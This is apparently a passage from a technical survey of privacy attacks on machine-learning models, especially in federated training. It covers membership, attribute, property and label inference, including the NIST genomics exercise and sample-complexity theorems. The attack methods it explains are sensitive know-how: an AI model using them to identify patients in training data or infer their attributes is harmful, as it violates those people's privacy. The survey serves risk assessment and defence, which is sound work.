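$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of parameters and $g_i$ is the direction in which training on record $i$ would move them. The attacker calculates $g_i$ for every candidate record and looks for the weights $\lambda_i$ that best reproduce $\theta$. A large weight suggests that the record was in the training set.

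When the attacker had none of the three kinds of knowledge, ImpMIA identified 5.32% of CINIC-10 members, compared with 2.27% for LiRA. When the attacker had all three, ImpMIA was weaker than LiRA, at 3.67%. ImpMIA needs the model's parameters, which every client in federated averaging receives, and a pool of candidates that includes a good part of the training data (all of it, in the main tests). A regional disease registry might provide such a pool for a group of hospitals, but most attackers would have nothing comparable. The tests used centrally trained models, so they don't show how well ImpMIA works on a model averaged from many clients.

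### Turning a score into an accusation

All these attacks produce a score, and the attacker must choose a cut-off above which a record counts as a member. Researchers often choose it using the target's real members and non-members, which an attacker can't do. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* uses shadow models to set the cut-off instead. Its attacker is otherwise very well equipped, with 256 shadow models and data from the right population.

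The cut-offs transferred poorly to models trained with standard techniques for reducing overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the attacker aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate averaged 0.033%. On average, 91% of accusations were correct when 10% of the candidates were members, but only 67% were correct when 1% were members. These figures varied widely between target models.

Better training also reduced the share of members that LiRA found. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 10.27% of members of the ordinary model, 2.72% when the developers used the techniques against overfitting, and 0.52% when they also started from a model pre-trained on a large public dataset. Test accuracy rose from 93.63% to 94.09% and then to 97.00%.

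### What changes in federated training

The measurements above all come from centrally trained models. In federated training, the server can also see each client's model before averaging. A hospital with 100 records contributes only a tenth of an average over 1,000 records, but its own model reflects its records much more strongly. A small dataset is also easier to overfit. If the server infers membership correctly, it also learns which hospital treated the patient.

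The other clients' models can partly replace shadow models. If four hospitals treat different patients, at most one of them trained on a given record, so the other three show how a model behaves without training on it. The comparison is imperfect because the hospitals may have different kinds of patients, but the server needs no extra records and almost no computing to make it.

A participating client normally sees only the average of the clients' updates, but it can learn how the model behaves on members and non-members by using its own training records as known members and records it held out of training as known non-members.

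Seeing many rounds should help as well, but it's unclear by how much. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues noted that earlier work had found that using intermediate models improved average performance, but they left open whether it also helps at low false-positive rates. Successive models share most of their training history, so 50 rounds provide much less evidence than 50 independent models would. The NIST exercise, described next, tested single clients' models in a federated setting but not an attacker who tracks changes between rounds.

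### The NIST genomics exercise

In the 2025 exercise, teams played a server colluding with one client and had to say which of four clients, if any, had trained on each of 73 soybean records. For each client, they had at most 95 relevant records that may have been used in training, and slightly fewer known non-members. Bertoli, who built the winning attack, judged this far too little data to train reliable shadow models.

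In the first of the attack's two stages, Bertoli trained seven standard classifiers to tell a client's relevant records from its known non-members, based on the client model's predictions. This treated every relevant record as a member, which was often wrong. For the colluding client, only 13 of the 23 relevant records were members, so 43% were mislabelled.

The second stage used the colluding client's known membership to correct for this. Bertoli trained another classifier on that client's records to predict true membership from the seven scores and the model's loss, so it could learn which of the noisy scores were reliable. Bertoli then adjusted the classifier to each of the other three clients using their known non-members, and assigned a record to a client only if the record's score for that client was high and clearly above its average across the three. In the original submission, Bertoli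 settled conflicts by looking at the scores, and later turned this judgement into a fixed rule.

The table gives the official result and two smaller tests that Bertoli ran separately. The middle columns cover only the colluding client, with 13 members and 103 non-members, and allow at most one false positive. The simplified version of LiRA in this test used known non-members instead of shadow models.

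| Privacy setting | Records assigned correctly, out of 73 | Members found by the winning attack, out of 13 | Members found by simplified LiRA, out of 13 | Accuracy of the shared model in a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 39 (53.42%) | 6 | 12 | About 93% |
| $\varepsilon = 200$ | 28 (38.36%) | 4 | 0 | 80% to 85% |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 18 (24.66%) | 0 | 0 | 16% to 47% |

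Random assignment would get about 26% right, or 19 records. Without differential privacy, the winning attack clearly beat both random assignment and the next-best entry, which got 22. At $\varepsilon = 200$, its lead over the next-best entry (28 to 21) was too small to rule out luck. But by a rough calculation, random assignment would get 28 or more right only 1% to 2% of the time, so the models probably still leaked some information. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the attack did no better than chance.

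The colluding client also revealed which of the 73 records were its own, so the attacker did not have to infer those. This probably added little to the score, because the attacker had the same information at $\varepsilon = 10$ and still did no better than chance.

The colluder's value seems to depend on the defence. Without differential privacy, simplified LiRA found 12 of the 13 members without using any known members, while the winning attack found six. At $\varepsilon = 200$, simplified LiRA found none and the winning attack found four. Known membership may matter most once noise has hidden the obvious signals. But the winning attack also combined more signals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of known membership. The comparison also covers only the client whose labels trained the second stage, and with only 13 members, each one found changes the true-positive rate by 7.7 percentage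 points.

In Bertoli's simulation of 50 rounds, protection lowered the shared model's accuracy by about 8 to 13 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 200$. At $\varepsilon = 10$, accuracy fell to between 16% and 47%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The simulation divided the data evenly between clients, and Bertoli expects larger losses when clients' data differs.

The attack and accuracy figures come from different kinds of training, so they don't describe one system's trade-off. The attacked models had trained for 100 passes over very few records, which encourages overfitting. In the simulation, clients made 1, 5 or 20 passes per round. A model trained as in the simulation may leak less, but Bertoli didn't run the attack on one. The exercise also tested no values between 200 and 10, so an intermediate value is still an option. Having 125,767 gene variants for so few records is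 an extreme case, so other federations may leak less and lose less accuracy.

### Are these attacks realistic?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the danger. They reviewed 13 attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, none of them federated. In their view, an attack is a genuine threat only if it meets five conditions:

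- The training data could reveal something sensitive. For certainty about a hidden attribute, they require data that covers a whole population and no matching records with different values of that attribute.
- The model isn't overfitted: its accuracy is at most 10 points higher on training data than on new data.
- The model is good enough for real use, with accuracy within 5% of the best available.
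- At least 95% of accusations are right when 10% of candidates are members.
- The attack costs less than training the target.

Only 16 of the 61 combinations met the demanding reliability condition, which requires an attack to identify at least 17.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge overfitting, 10 met the overfitting condition, and 7 of those also had a competitive model. No attack met all of the last four conditions.

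The review shows that much of the published evidence comes from poor models, but this doesn't prove that attacks fail against good ones. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, by an overlapping group of researchers, provides more direct evidence. Its CIFAR-10 model with 97% accuracy meets the review's conditions on overfitting and quality, and LiRA identified only 0.52% of its training examples at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For large, well-trained image classifiers, this supports the review's view that the threat is small.

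Several of the conditions are less convincing as general rules. The gap between training and test accuracy, for example, is a poor measure of overfitting. The same study's ordinary CIFAR-10 model had a gap of 6.3 points, which meets the condition, yet its loss was 71 times as high on new data as on training data, and LiRA identified 10.27% of its members. Carlini and colleagues likewise found that some models were 100 times as vulnerable as others with the same gap.

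The cost condition has a similar problem because the compute an attack needs depends on the target model. The review rates any attack with two or more extra models as expensive, but if the target takes six minutes to train, four shadow models take 24 minutes. Shadow models for a small hospital federation may be just as quick to train.

The condition on sensitive data is also too strict when membership itself is the secret. If a model was trained only on records from an HIV clinic, showing that someone's record was among them exposes that person, even if the clinic treats a small fraction of all people with HIV. The review acknowledges this risk, but argues that an attacker can't be sure of a match when other people share the details the attacker knows. That argument is much weaker for a full genome, which is practically unique.

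The assumed share of members, 10%, should also be checked. It may be far too high if the attacker picks people at random, or too low if the attacker already knows that someone had heart failure and was treated at a participating hospital. In the second case, that knowledge makes a moderately reliable attack more useful.

Carlini and colleagues, however, argued in 2021 that earlier evaluations understated the risk by relying on weak attacks and average accuracy. The NIST exercise supports their point. An assessor who tried only simplified LiRA at $\varepsilon = 200$ would have found no members of the colluding client at the strictest setting, and might have declared that client's model safe. The winning attack found four of the 13 members with at most one false accusation. This falls short of the review's 95% standard, but if the records had belonged to patients, four correct identifications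 out of at most five accusations would have been a serious breach.

An assessor can reasonably share the review's optimism about a large, accurate model with little overfitting, but not about a federation where a dishonest server can inspect models trained on a few dozen records. The defender knows which records were used in training, so a first check doesn't need shadow models. Dodd and colleagues compared image classifiers' losses on training and test data, and used the share of test records with unusually high losses to predict LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The typical error was 3.6 percentage points across ten model designs and four datasets. The prediction is accurate enough to flag a badly exposed model, but not to distinguish a true-positive rate of 0.5% from one of 3%. They tested centrally trained models, so in a federation each client should run the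 check on the model it sends to the server as well as on the shared one.

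## How many reference samples membership inference needs in theory

In the 2024 tests of RMIA with 254 shadow models, the attack stopped improving once the attacker had about 250 records for comparison. Either further records contain nothing useful, or the attack can't use them. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman proved that the second explanation can be right in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025). In one simple learning problem, an attacker may need many more reference samples than there are training records, and most practical attacks gain nothing from having that many.

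### Attacking a noisy average

The learning problem is to estimate an average. There are $n$ training records, each a list of $d$ numbers, such as a patient's lab results. They come from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. In the main case, the algorithm publishes the average of the records plus random noise:

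$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i + \rho Z, \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The extra error $\rho$ is the size of the noise relative to the natural spread of the data. If a lab result has a standard deviation of 15 across patients, $\rho = 0.1$ means the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5. This setup resembles one step of collaborative training, where a server averages gradients and may add noise for privacy.

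The attacker has the published average, $m$ reference samples and a target record, which belongs either to a random member or to a new person from the same population. An attack succeeds if it recognises at least 51% of members and wrongly accuses at most 49% of non-members. This low threshold makes an impossibility result stronger, because an attacker who can't meet it also can't identify members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

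An attacker with unlimited reference samples would know $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ exactly. The best test would then be to calculate the score

$$(X - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\hat{\mu} - \mu)$$

and call the target $X$ a member if the score is high. The score measures whether the target differs from the population average in the same ways as the published average does. Members score $d/n$ on average and non-members score 0, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d(1/n + \rho^2)}$ in both groups. The gap between the groups, in standard deviations, is therefore

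$$\frac{d/n}{\sqrt{d(1/n + \rho^2)}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n + n^2\rho^2}}$$

Each extra number in a record gives the attacker a little more evidence, while more training records or more noise weaken that evidence. A fully informed attacker succeeds once $d$ is on the order of $n + n^2\rho^2$. Haghifam and colleagues credit this threshold to a 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues.

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the threshold is 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,000. If each record contains that many numbers, members score 101 on average, with a standard deviation of 101. A cut-off halfway between the two groups' average scores would correctly identify about 69% of members and misclassify about 31% of non-members as members.

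### A hundred times the training set

A real attacker has to learn about the population from reference samples. The main theorem covers cases where $d$ is large enough for a fully informed attacker to succeed. It shows that an attacker who doesn't know the covariance needs

$$m \gtrsim n + n^2\rho^2$$

where $\gtrsim$ means "at least, up to a constant factor". The formula is the same as for the dimension, but it now counts people instead of numbers per person. In the example, the attacker needs on the order of 1,010,000 reference samples, about 101 times the size of the training set.

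This figure illustrates how the requirement grows, but the theorem doesn't prove that an attacker with 500,000 samples would fail. The proof gives one concrete set of constants. With those constants, the theorem applies only if $n + n^2\rho^2$ is at least $10^{19}$, and it rules out success only for attackers whose sample count is at most six millionths of $n + n^2\rho^2$. Haghifam and colleagues did not try to find better constants.

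They also describe an attack that works with on the order of $d$ reference samples. It uses most of them to estimate the covariance, a smaller group to estimate the mean, and one to compare with the target. When $d$ is close to the threshold, this sample count matches the lower bound, so the theorem gives the right growth rate. When $d$ is much larger, the number of samples required is somewhere between the lower bound and the attack's sample count, but nobody knows where.

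The requirement is much lower for small training sets, because one term grows with the square of $n$. For a hospital with 100 records and $\rho = 0.1$, the formula gives only 200 reference samples. The theorem therefore gives a small federation no reason to think that attackers need enormous datasets.

### Learning which directions are noisy

The attacker uses most of the reference samples to learn the covariance. To see why the covariance is needed, suppose the data varies with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 100 in another. The target record is one standard deviation above average in both directions, and the published average is a tenth of a standard deviation too high in both. If the attacker multiplies the record's deviation by the published average's deviation in each direction, the first direction adds 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 to the score and the second adds 100 × 10 = 1,000. Chance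 variation in the second direction then far outweighs everything else. Dividing by the variances, 1 and 10,000, reduces both contributions to 0.1. The informed attacker's test adds up a huge number of small, balanced contributions like these.

A noisy direction can be a single lab result that varies a lot, which an attacker could easily spot, or a combination of many results that rise and fall together, for example with body size. The proof places $k$ such combinations at random in the data and gives them far larger variance than the other directions. Each reference sample reveals at most one more of them, so an attacker with fewer than $k$ samples always misses at least one.

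A few hidden directions are enough to make the attack fail. If 100 remain in the example, the gap between members' and non-members' scores drops from one standard deviation to about 0.01. Haghifam and colleagues show that, without further knowledge of the population, the attacker can otherwise use only the overall sizes of the target record and the published average, which don't help enough either.

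Haghifam and colleagues also considered estimating only the target's score, the one number the attacker needs, instead of the whole covariance. Even estimating such a score to within 50% requires on the order of $d$ samples.

### What changes when the attacker knows the covariance

If the attacker knows the covariance but not the mean, the number of reference samples needed near the threshold falls to the order of $\min(n, 1/\rho^2)$, or about 100 in the example. The attacker then has to estimate only the population mean, and gains little from an estimate more precise than the published average. The published average is off by about 0.1 standard deviations in each direction, and an estimate from 100 records is off by about the same amount, since 1/√100 = 0.1.

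The table shows both requirements for 10,000 training records, ignoring constant factors:

| Extra error $\rho$ | Reference samples, covariance unknown | Reference samples, covariance known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10,100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,010,000 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 25,010,000 | 4 |

More noise thus raises one requirement and lowers the other. It doesn't make the informed attacker's job easier overall, because each record must also contain more numbers for the attack to work.

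Knowing the covariance also lets the attacker make up for missing samples with more detailed records. In that case, the attack requires

$$d \gtrsim n + n^2\rho^2 + \frac{n^2}{m}$$

In the example, the last term is 1,000,000 with 100 reference samples and 10,000,000 with 10, so the attack can still work with 10 samples if the records are several times as long. An attacker who doesn't know the covariance can't use longer records to make up for fewer samples, because the lower bound of $n + n^2\rho^2$ samples holds for any record length.

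The kind of knowledge an attacker has can therefore matter more than the amount. In this problem, an attacker who knows the covariance can do with 100 records what would otherwise take roughly a million. An assessor who counts only the records an attacker could obtain may miss other sources of the covariance. Published correlations between lab results might supply part of it, as might a statistical model that someone else fitted to similar patients.

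### A flat attack is not a flat risk

Haghifam and colleagues distinguish two kinds of membership test. Both call the target a member if a score $\psi$ reaches a cut-off $\tau$, but they use the population $\mathcal{D}$ differently:

$$\psi(X, \hat{\mu}) \ge \tau(X, \mathcal{D}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \psi(X, \hat{\mu}, \mathcal{D}) \ge \tau(X, \mathcal{D})$$

In the test on the left, the score depends only on the target and the published result, and the attacker uses reference samples only to set the cut-off. For a fixed false-positive rate such as 5%, a fixed number of shadow models trained on $n$ records each is enough to set it, so on the order of $n$ samples are as good as complete knowledge of the population. In the test on the right, the score also depends on knowledge of the population, as the informed attacker's score depends on $\Sigma^{-1}$, and adding samples can keep improving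 the score well beyond $n$.

Haghifam and colleagues say that existing shadow-model attacks, including LiRA and RMIA, use reference data only to set the cut-off. LiRA and RMIA use it to judge what confidence to expect from a model. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) likewise describes RMIA's comparison with other records as calibration that puts the scores of different targets on a common scale.

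Suppose an assessor runs an attack that uses reference samples only to set its cut-off, with 10,000, 20,000 and 1,000,000 samples, and finds no improvement after 20,000. More data could still increase the risk, which depends on the best possible attack at each data level. A test that uses the covariance in its score, for example, might start working only near a million samples. The assessor should therefore write that "LiRA stopped improving at 20,000 records", not that further data is harmless. The risk may still be flat, because setting only the cut-off is the best possible strategy in some settings, but the flat curve alone doesn't show that this is such a setting.

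Oakley, Stites and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release*, provide a small example. They attacked the published averages of tiny datasets, each with fewer than 16 records. The population was a standard artificial one with eight two-valued attributes. One test used only the average of each attribute, while the other also learned how the attributes depend on each other. The table gives the probability that each test ranks a random member above a random non-member, which would be 0.5 for guessing:

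| Reference records | Averages only | Averages and relationships |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.689 | 0.770 |
| 50 | 0.685 | 0.768 |
| 100 | 0.683 | 0.768 |

With the same 10 records, the second test gives a clearly stronger attack than the first, whose curve is flat and reaches only about 0.69. Running only the first test would therefore underestimate how much the data reveals. The second curve is flat too, probably because a few records are enough to learn the main relationships between eight attributes. Even complete knowledge of the population gave only 0.763. The second test's advantage also varies between populations. On another population, Oakley and colleagues found that the two tests performed equally well when both had complete knowledge.

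Azize and Basu (2024), in *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others*, tested the same idea on trained models. Their attacker sees every step of training, as a participant in federated learning might, and compares the target's gradient with the average gradient of each batch of 64 records. The simpler version multiplies the two gradients directly. The other first corrects for the covariance of gradients, which the attacker estimates from 1,000 reference points.

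For a target of medium difficulty, the correction raised the ranking probability from 0.61 to 0.99 for a simple classifier of clothing images, and from 0.64 to 0.77 for a larger network on CIFAR-10. The reference points came from the training data itself, so most attackers couldn't have obtained them. The experiment also had no separate clients and didn't vary the number of reference points. It shows that knowing the covariance can help an attacker a lot, but not how much data the attacker needs to learn it. The clothing classifier had far more parameters (7,850) than there were reference points, which suggests that real gradients may be easier to learn about than those in the theorem's worst case.

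### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers one estimation problem, normally distributed data, and algorithms that add independent noise to an average. It shows that no single attack with too few samples works against *every* combination of population and algorithm. An attack designed for one system might need far fewer samples.

In the hardest cases, the noise has the same shape as the population's covariance, so the attacker doesn't know its shape either. Standard differentially private training instead adds equally strong noise to every parameter, so an operator who uses it can't cite the theorem as evidence that attackers would need a million records. Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether a single algorithm could be this hard to attack.

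These results are also for a randomly chosen member, and unusual people are easier to identify. Azize and Basu proved that, for averages of data with independent attributes, a record's exposure depends on its distance from the population average after each attribute is divided by its standard deviation. For a fully informed attacker in the example, a record twice as far away as usual has a gap of two standard deviations instead of one. By their formula, the chance of identifying it at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rises from about 2% to 14%.

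*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) found a similar distance term in linear regression and extended the idea approximately to neural networks. In seven of eight combinations of dataset and model, its scores were better than simpler measures for finding the records most exposed to LiRA. Defenders could use such scores to see whose records need the most protection.

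The theorem assumes that the attacker has an exact copy of the target's record, which makes the attack easier. Berrang, Ryan and Wooldridge (2026), in *Revisiting Assumptions for Membership Inference on Summary Statistics*, relaxed this assumption for attacks on published averages. The attacks tolerated a good deal of artificial noise and some missing fields, but real changes in people's data over time weakened them much more than expected from the tests with artificial noise. A patient's lab results from two years ago may be a poor substitute for the ones in the training set, however many reference samples the attacker has.

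As of December 2026, nobody appears to have extended the theorem to neural networks or to federated training over many rounds. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, come closest in one respect. They prove that an attacker with a reliable enough membership test can recover training records by running the test on a list of candidates. Their attacker designs the data distribution and knows its parameters. For one class of learning problems, the attacker can use samples instead of this knowledge, and the number needed is polynomial in the size of the problem. Since $n^2$ is also polynomial, the result doesn't show that an attacker could collect enough samples in practice.

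Each round of training gives the attacker another average to compare with the target, but the covariance of the gradients changes as the model learns, so the attacker may have to estimate it again. Azize and Basu reused one estimate for a whole pass over the data, and the attack still worked. If an attacker could plausibly have far more matched records than the training set contains, an assessor should therefore test at least one attack that uses the covariance in its score, alongside LiRA or RMIA.

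## Inferring attributes, properties and labels, and subtracting what the data alone reveals

Other people's records can't show on their own whether a particular patient was in the training data, but they can support good guesses about other facts, such as that patient's ethnicity. An attack that infers a missing fact may therefore owe most of its success to the auxiliary data. To find the model's contribution, an assessor has to subtract the model-free baseline at the same data level $d$:

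$$\Delta(d) = S_{\text{data + model}}(d) - S_{\text{data}}(d)$$

Both success rates $S$ must cover the same targets and use the same measure.

### Hospital records with and without the model

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022), Jayaraman and Evans measured both rates with several amounts of attacker data. They trained a small neural network centrally on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures each patient had. The attacker knew the details of 10,000 of these patients except their ethnicity, and had to pick the 100 most likely to be Hispanic.

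The attacker without the model trained a network of their own on complete records of other patients, and used it to predict ethnicity from the other fields. Statisticians call this imputation. The attacker with white-box access did the same, but also used the complete records to find the ten units inside the hospital model whose activity best tracked Hispanic ethnicity, and combined the two signals. The table gives the share of the 100 picks that were right, averaged over five runs:

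| Attacker's complete records | Without the model | With white-box access | Model's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

With more auxiliary data, the attack was stronger but gained less from access to the model. With 5,000 records, that gain was smaller than the variation between runs. With 50 records, access to the model gave the attacker a precision that would otherwise have required between 500 and 5,000 records.

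How much the model matters therefore depends on how much data an attacker would realistically have. Jayaraman and Evans built their dataset from a public file of Texas hospital discharges, so an attacker targeting this population could have downloaded far more than 5,000 records for free. The lower rows are more relevant for populations with no such file.

The exact contributions in those rows are less certain than they look. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic, so picking 100 at random would give a precision of about 0.28. The attacker with 50 records and no model did worse, at 0.24. Measured against random picking, the model's contribution falls from 0.26 to 0.22. It may be smaller still, because without the model, 50 records from the seven largest hospitals gave a precision of 0.40, and 50 from the 266 smallest gave 0.37. Those samples matched the training data less well, so the 0.24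 probably reflects an unreliable method and understates what 50 records can reveal.

The result in the middle row depends on how the attacker combines the signals. Multiplying them raised precision with 500 records from 0.51 to 0.62, which would put the model's contribution at 0.23. But the same method reached only 0.42 with 50 records. The safest reading is that the model helped attackers who had 500 records or fewer and barely helped those with 5,000.

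A second dataset shows how a weak baseline can exaggerate the danger. Here the model predicted from US census records whether people earned more than $90,000, and the attacker looked for people of Asian race, who made up about 6% of the population:

| Attacker's complete records | Without the model | With white-box access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | −0.04 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
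| 50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

The difference of 0.60 is misleading because an attacker with 500 records could discard 450 of them and reach about 0.55 without the model. The model therefore contributed at most about 0.30. The baseline for any amount of data should be at least as high as random guessing and the baseline for any smaller amount. It also helps to try several simple prediction methods, because an attacker would use whichever worked best.

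Distribution shift weakened the attack both with and without the model. When the 5,000 Texas records came only from the 266 smallest hospitals, where fewer patients were Hispanic, precision fell to 0.44 without the model and 0.50 with it. Without the model, records from the seven largest hospitals gave a precision of 0.63, about the same as matched records.

### Who the model exposes

A model can expose people whom the data alone would not, even if it adds almost nothing on average. With 5,000 records, Jayaraman and Evans looked for patients who were at most 30% likely to be Hispanic according to imputation but whom the white-box attack flagged strongly. They found about 76 in each run. Only about half of these patients (about 39) were Hispanic, but an attacker relying on data alone would have missed them.

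Jayaraman and Evans then removed those 39 patients from the training data and retrained the model. On average, about 23 of them were still exposed, and about 11 other Hispanic patients were newly exposed. The model had mostly learned how ethnicity relates to other details in the population, so patients could not protect themselves by withholding their records.

An assessor should therefore also run the attack on people whose data was not used in training. If the attack works better on people whose data was used, the difference is the added risk of taking part. If it works equally well on both groups but better than the model-free baseline, the model exposes everyone in the population. Differential privacy is designed to limit only the added risk of taking part.

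Attackers who could only query the model gained very little. Using the model's confidence alone gave a precision of 0.28, the same as picking at random, and combining it with imputation gave 0.60, 0.42 and 0.33 at the three data levels. Three black-box attacks that did not use imputation identified patients' ethnicity correctly between 58% and 64% of the time. Always answering "not Hispanic" would have been right 72% of the time, so those accuracies don't by themselves show a leak.

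Clients in federated averaging have white-box access, so the white-box figures are more relevant. But Jayaraman and Evans tested a centrally trained model, and averaging over many clients could change how strongly individual neurons correlate with an attribute.

### Learning to read other participants' updates

Melis and colleagues showed in 2018 how a participant in collaborative training can infer properties of other participants' data, for example whether their photos show people wearing sunglasses. In each round, the attacker takes auxiliary records with and without the property and calculates the update each group would produce from the current model. After many rounds, the attacker trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart. The attacker then subtracts their own update from the change in the shared model and applies the classifier to the remainder, which comes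 from the other participants. Training the classifier took less than a minute on average.

When two participants trained a model to recognise gender, the attack perfectly separated batches of photos with sunglasses from batches without. The model had learned to represent sunglasses even though they had almost no correlation with gender in the data.

Melis and colleagues did not report a separate model-free baseline, but it can be worked out from their design. Half of the other participant's batches had the property, and the attacker's own photos contained no clue about which ones. Without the updates, the attacker could only have guessed, so all performance above chance came from the updates. This reasoning does not hold when an attacker wants to infer a property of a participant's entire dataset. For example, an attacker might learn from a clinic's website that it trains on records of HIV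 patients, in which case correctly inferring this from the updates would add nothing.

An attacker can easily find the data needed to infer general properties. Any large collection of labelled photos is enough to detect sunglasses, and texts with typical words such as "knee" or "pregnancy" are enough to infer which kind of doctor a set of reviews is about. But to detect a specific person in someone's photos, the attacker needs other photos of that person, and to detect an author, the attacker needs a good sample of texts known to be by that author.

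The experiments gave the attacker a lot of such data. One photo dataset had 18,809 pictures of 100 people, split evenly between the attacker and the target, so the attacker had an average of about 94 pictures of each person. The same split of 16,207 reviews by ten people gave the attacker about 810 reviews per author. A relative or colleague might have 94 photos of someone, but few attackers have 810 texts by a person who does not publish. With this much data, the attack could detect three of five people fairly reliably when the person appeared in half of a batch's photos, and could recognise every author when that author had written only 30% of a batch.

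The attack sometimes failed even when the attacker had as many photos of a person as the target did. In tests of federated averaging with three and five participants, it detected two people but not two others, possibly because the model had not learned to distinguish their faces. More participants also made the task harder. When participants shared an update after every batch, the attack still detected sunglasses fairly well with 12 participants but did worse with more, though it could recognise some authors even with 30.

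Melis and colleagues never varied the amount of auxiliary data, so nobody can calculate from their results how much additional data helps. An attacker with ten photos of the target might do almost as well as one with 94, or might fail completely.

### Profiling a user's most common class

Later work did vary the amount of data. *PPA* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studied a malicious server that tries to infer which class is most common in a user's data, such as the most common facial expression in their selfies. The server briefly retrains a copy of the user's model on auxiliary examples of each class. Retraining on a class that the user has many examples of changes the model only slightly, because the model has already learned that class. The server also chooses which other users' models to average with this user's, which makes the signal clearer.

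In the main test of auxiliary data, there were seven facial expressions, and a single one accounted for 62.5% of a user's photos:

| Auxiliary photos per expression | Total auxiliary photos | Accuracy | Points gained per 100 extra photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 14.3% | |
| 20 | 140 | 67.5% | 38.0 |
| 100 | 700 | 81.9% | 2.6 |
| 150 | 1,050 | 86% | 1.2 |

Most of the gain came from the first 140 photos, which an attacker could take from a public dataset. The gain from the last step is too small to rely on. In a similar test with 150 photos per expression, accuracy ranged from 74% to 100% across four users, so a different choice of users could easily change the average by four points.

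The only baseline Zhou and colleagues reported is 14.3%, the accuracy of guessing at random among seven expressions. This is fair if every expression is equally likely to be a user's favourite, but most people probably smile in most of their selfies. If smiles were the most common expression for 60% of users, an attacker could get 60% right by always answering "happy", and the 67.5% achieved with 20 photos per expression would be only 7.5 points better. An assessor can't use these accuracies to measure leakage without knowing how preferences vary between users. The attack is most worrying for people with unusual preferences, because an attacker who always guessed the most common expression would get them wrong.

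### Completing a model with a few labels

In some vertical federated learning systems, the protocol reveals the active party's labels, for example through the gradient signs described earlier. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks* (2021) showed that even averages over a batch of records can be unsafe to share. Auxiliary labels matter most when the active party runs the model's last layers itself, which hides the predictions from the passive parties.

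Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, showed how an attacker can get around this with a few labelled examples. During training, the passive party's part of the model learns to turn its features into a form that helps predict the labels. The attacker adds new final layers to this part and trains the result on the labelled examples and the unlabelled records it already has. It can then predict labels for anyone whose features it holds, including people not in the training set.

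In most of the tests, two parties each held half of the features, for example half of each image:

| Task | Labelled examples | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, 10 classes | 40 | 80.24% | 62.99% |
| CINIC-10 images, 10 classes | 40 | 72.06% | 54.40% |
| CIFAR-100 images, 100 classes, correct label among the top five | 400 | 62.67% | 43.19% |
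| Yahoo questions and answers, 10 topics | 100 | 63.35% | 63.70% |
| Clicks on online adverts, 2 classes | 100 | 68.28% | 67.85% |

On a set of breast-tissue images, 70 labels gave an F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, of 0.76 out of 1.

Comparing the last two columns separates what the model reveals about its training records from what it reveals about everyone. On CIFAR-10, the attack was 17 points more accurate for training records, so taking part reduced participants' privacy. For the advert clicks and the Yahoo texts, the accuracy was practically the same in both columns.

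Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy the labels cheaply from its own employees. Those employees may differ from the people in the training set, though, and the experiments did not test that kind of distribution shift.

For CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues also reported what the attacker could do without the trained part of the model. They ran the same training method with the same labels but started from random parameters:

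| Labelled examples | With the trained part | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.54% | 11.57% | 53.97 |
| 20 | 70.80% | 11.87% | 58.93 |
| 40 | 80.24% | 16.98% | 63.26 |
| 120 | 84.06% | 18.66% | 65.40 |
| 320 | 85.44% | 32.86% | 52.58 |

Additional labels help the attack much less after the first 40. Each label added about half a point between 10 and 40 labels, but only about a fiftieth of a point between 40 and 320. At 40 labels, tampering with training helped slightly more than tripling the labels. An active version of the attack, which makes the shared model rely more on the attacker's part, reached 84.84% with 40 labels, while the ordinary version reached 84.06% with 120.

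Unlike in the Texas experiment, the model's apparent contribution remained above 50 points at every level. But the baseline is probably much too low. Fu and colleagues left out the standard technique of training on flipped and cropped copies of the images, because it would not suit other kinds of data. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that sorted CIFAR-10 images into the right groups with 79% accuracy using no labels. That method used whole images instead of halves, but an attacker with 40 labels and a modern method should still do far better than 17%.

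Fu and colleagues gave no such baseline for the other five datasets. A party with half of the features and 100 labels might predict advert clicks almost as well on its own, in which case 68% accuracy would be no reason to avoid the collaboration.

### An attack that needs no labels

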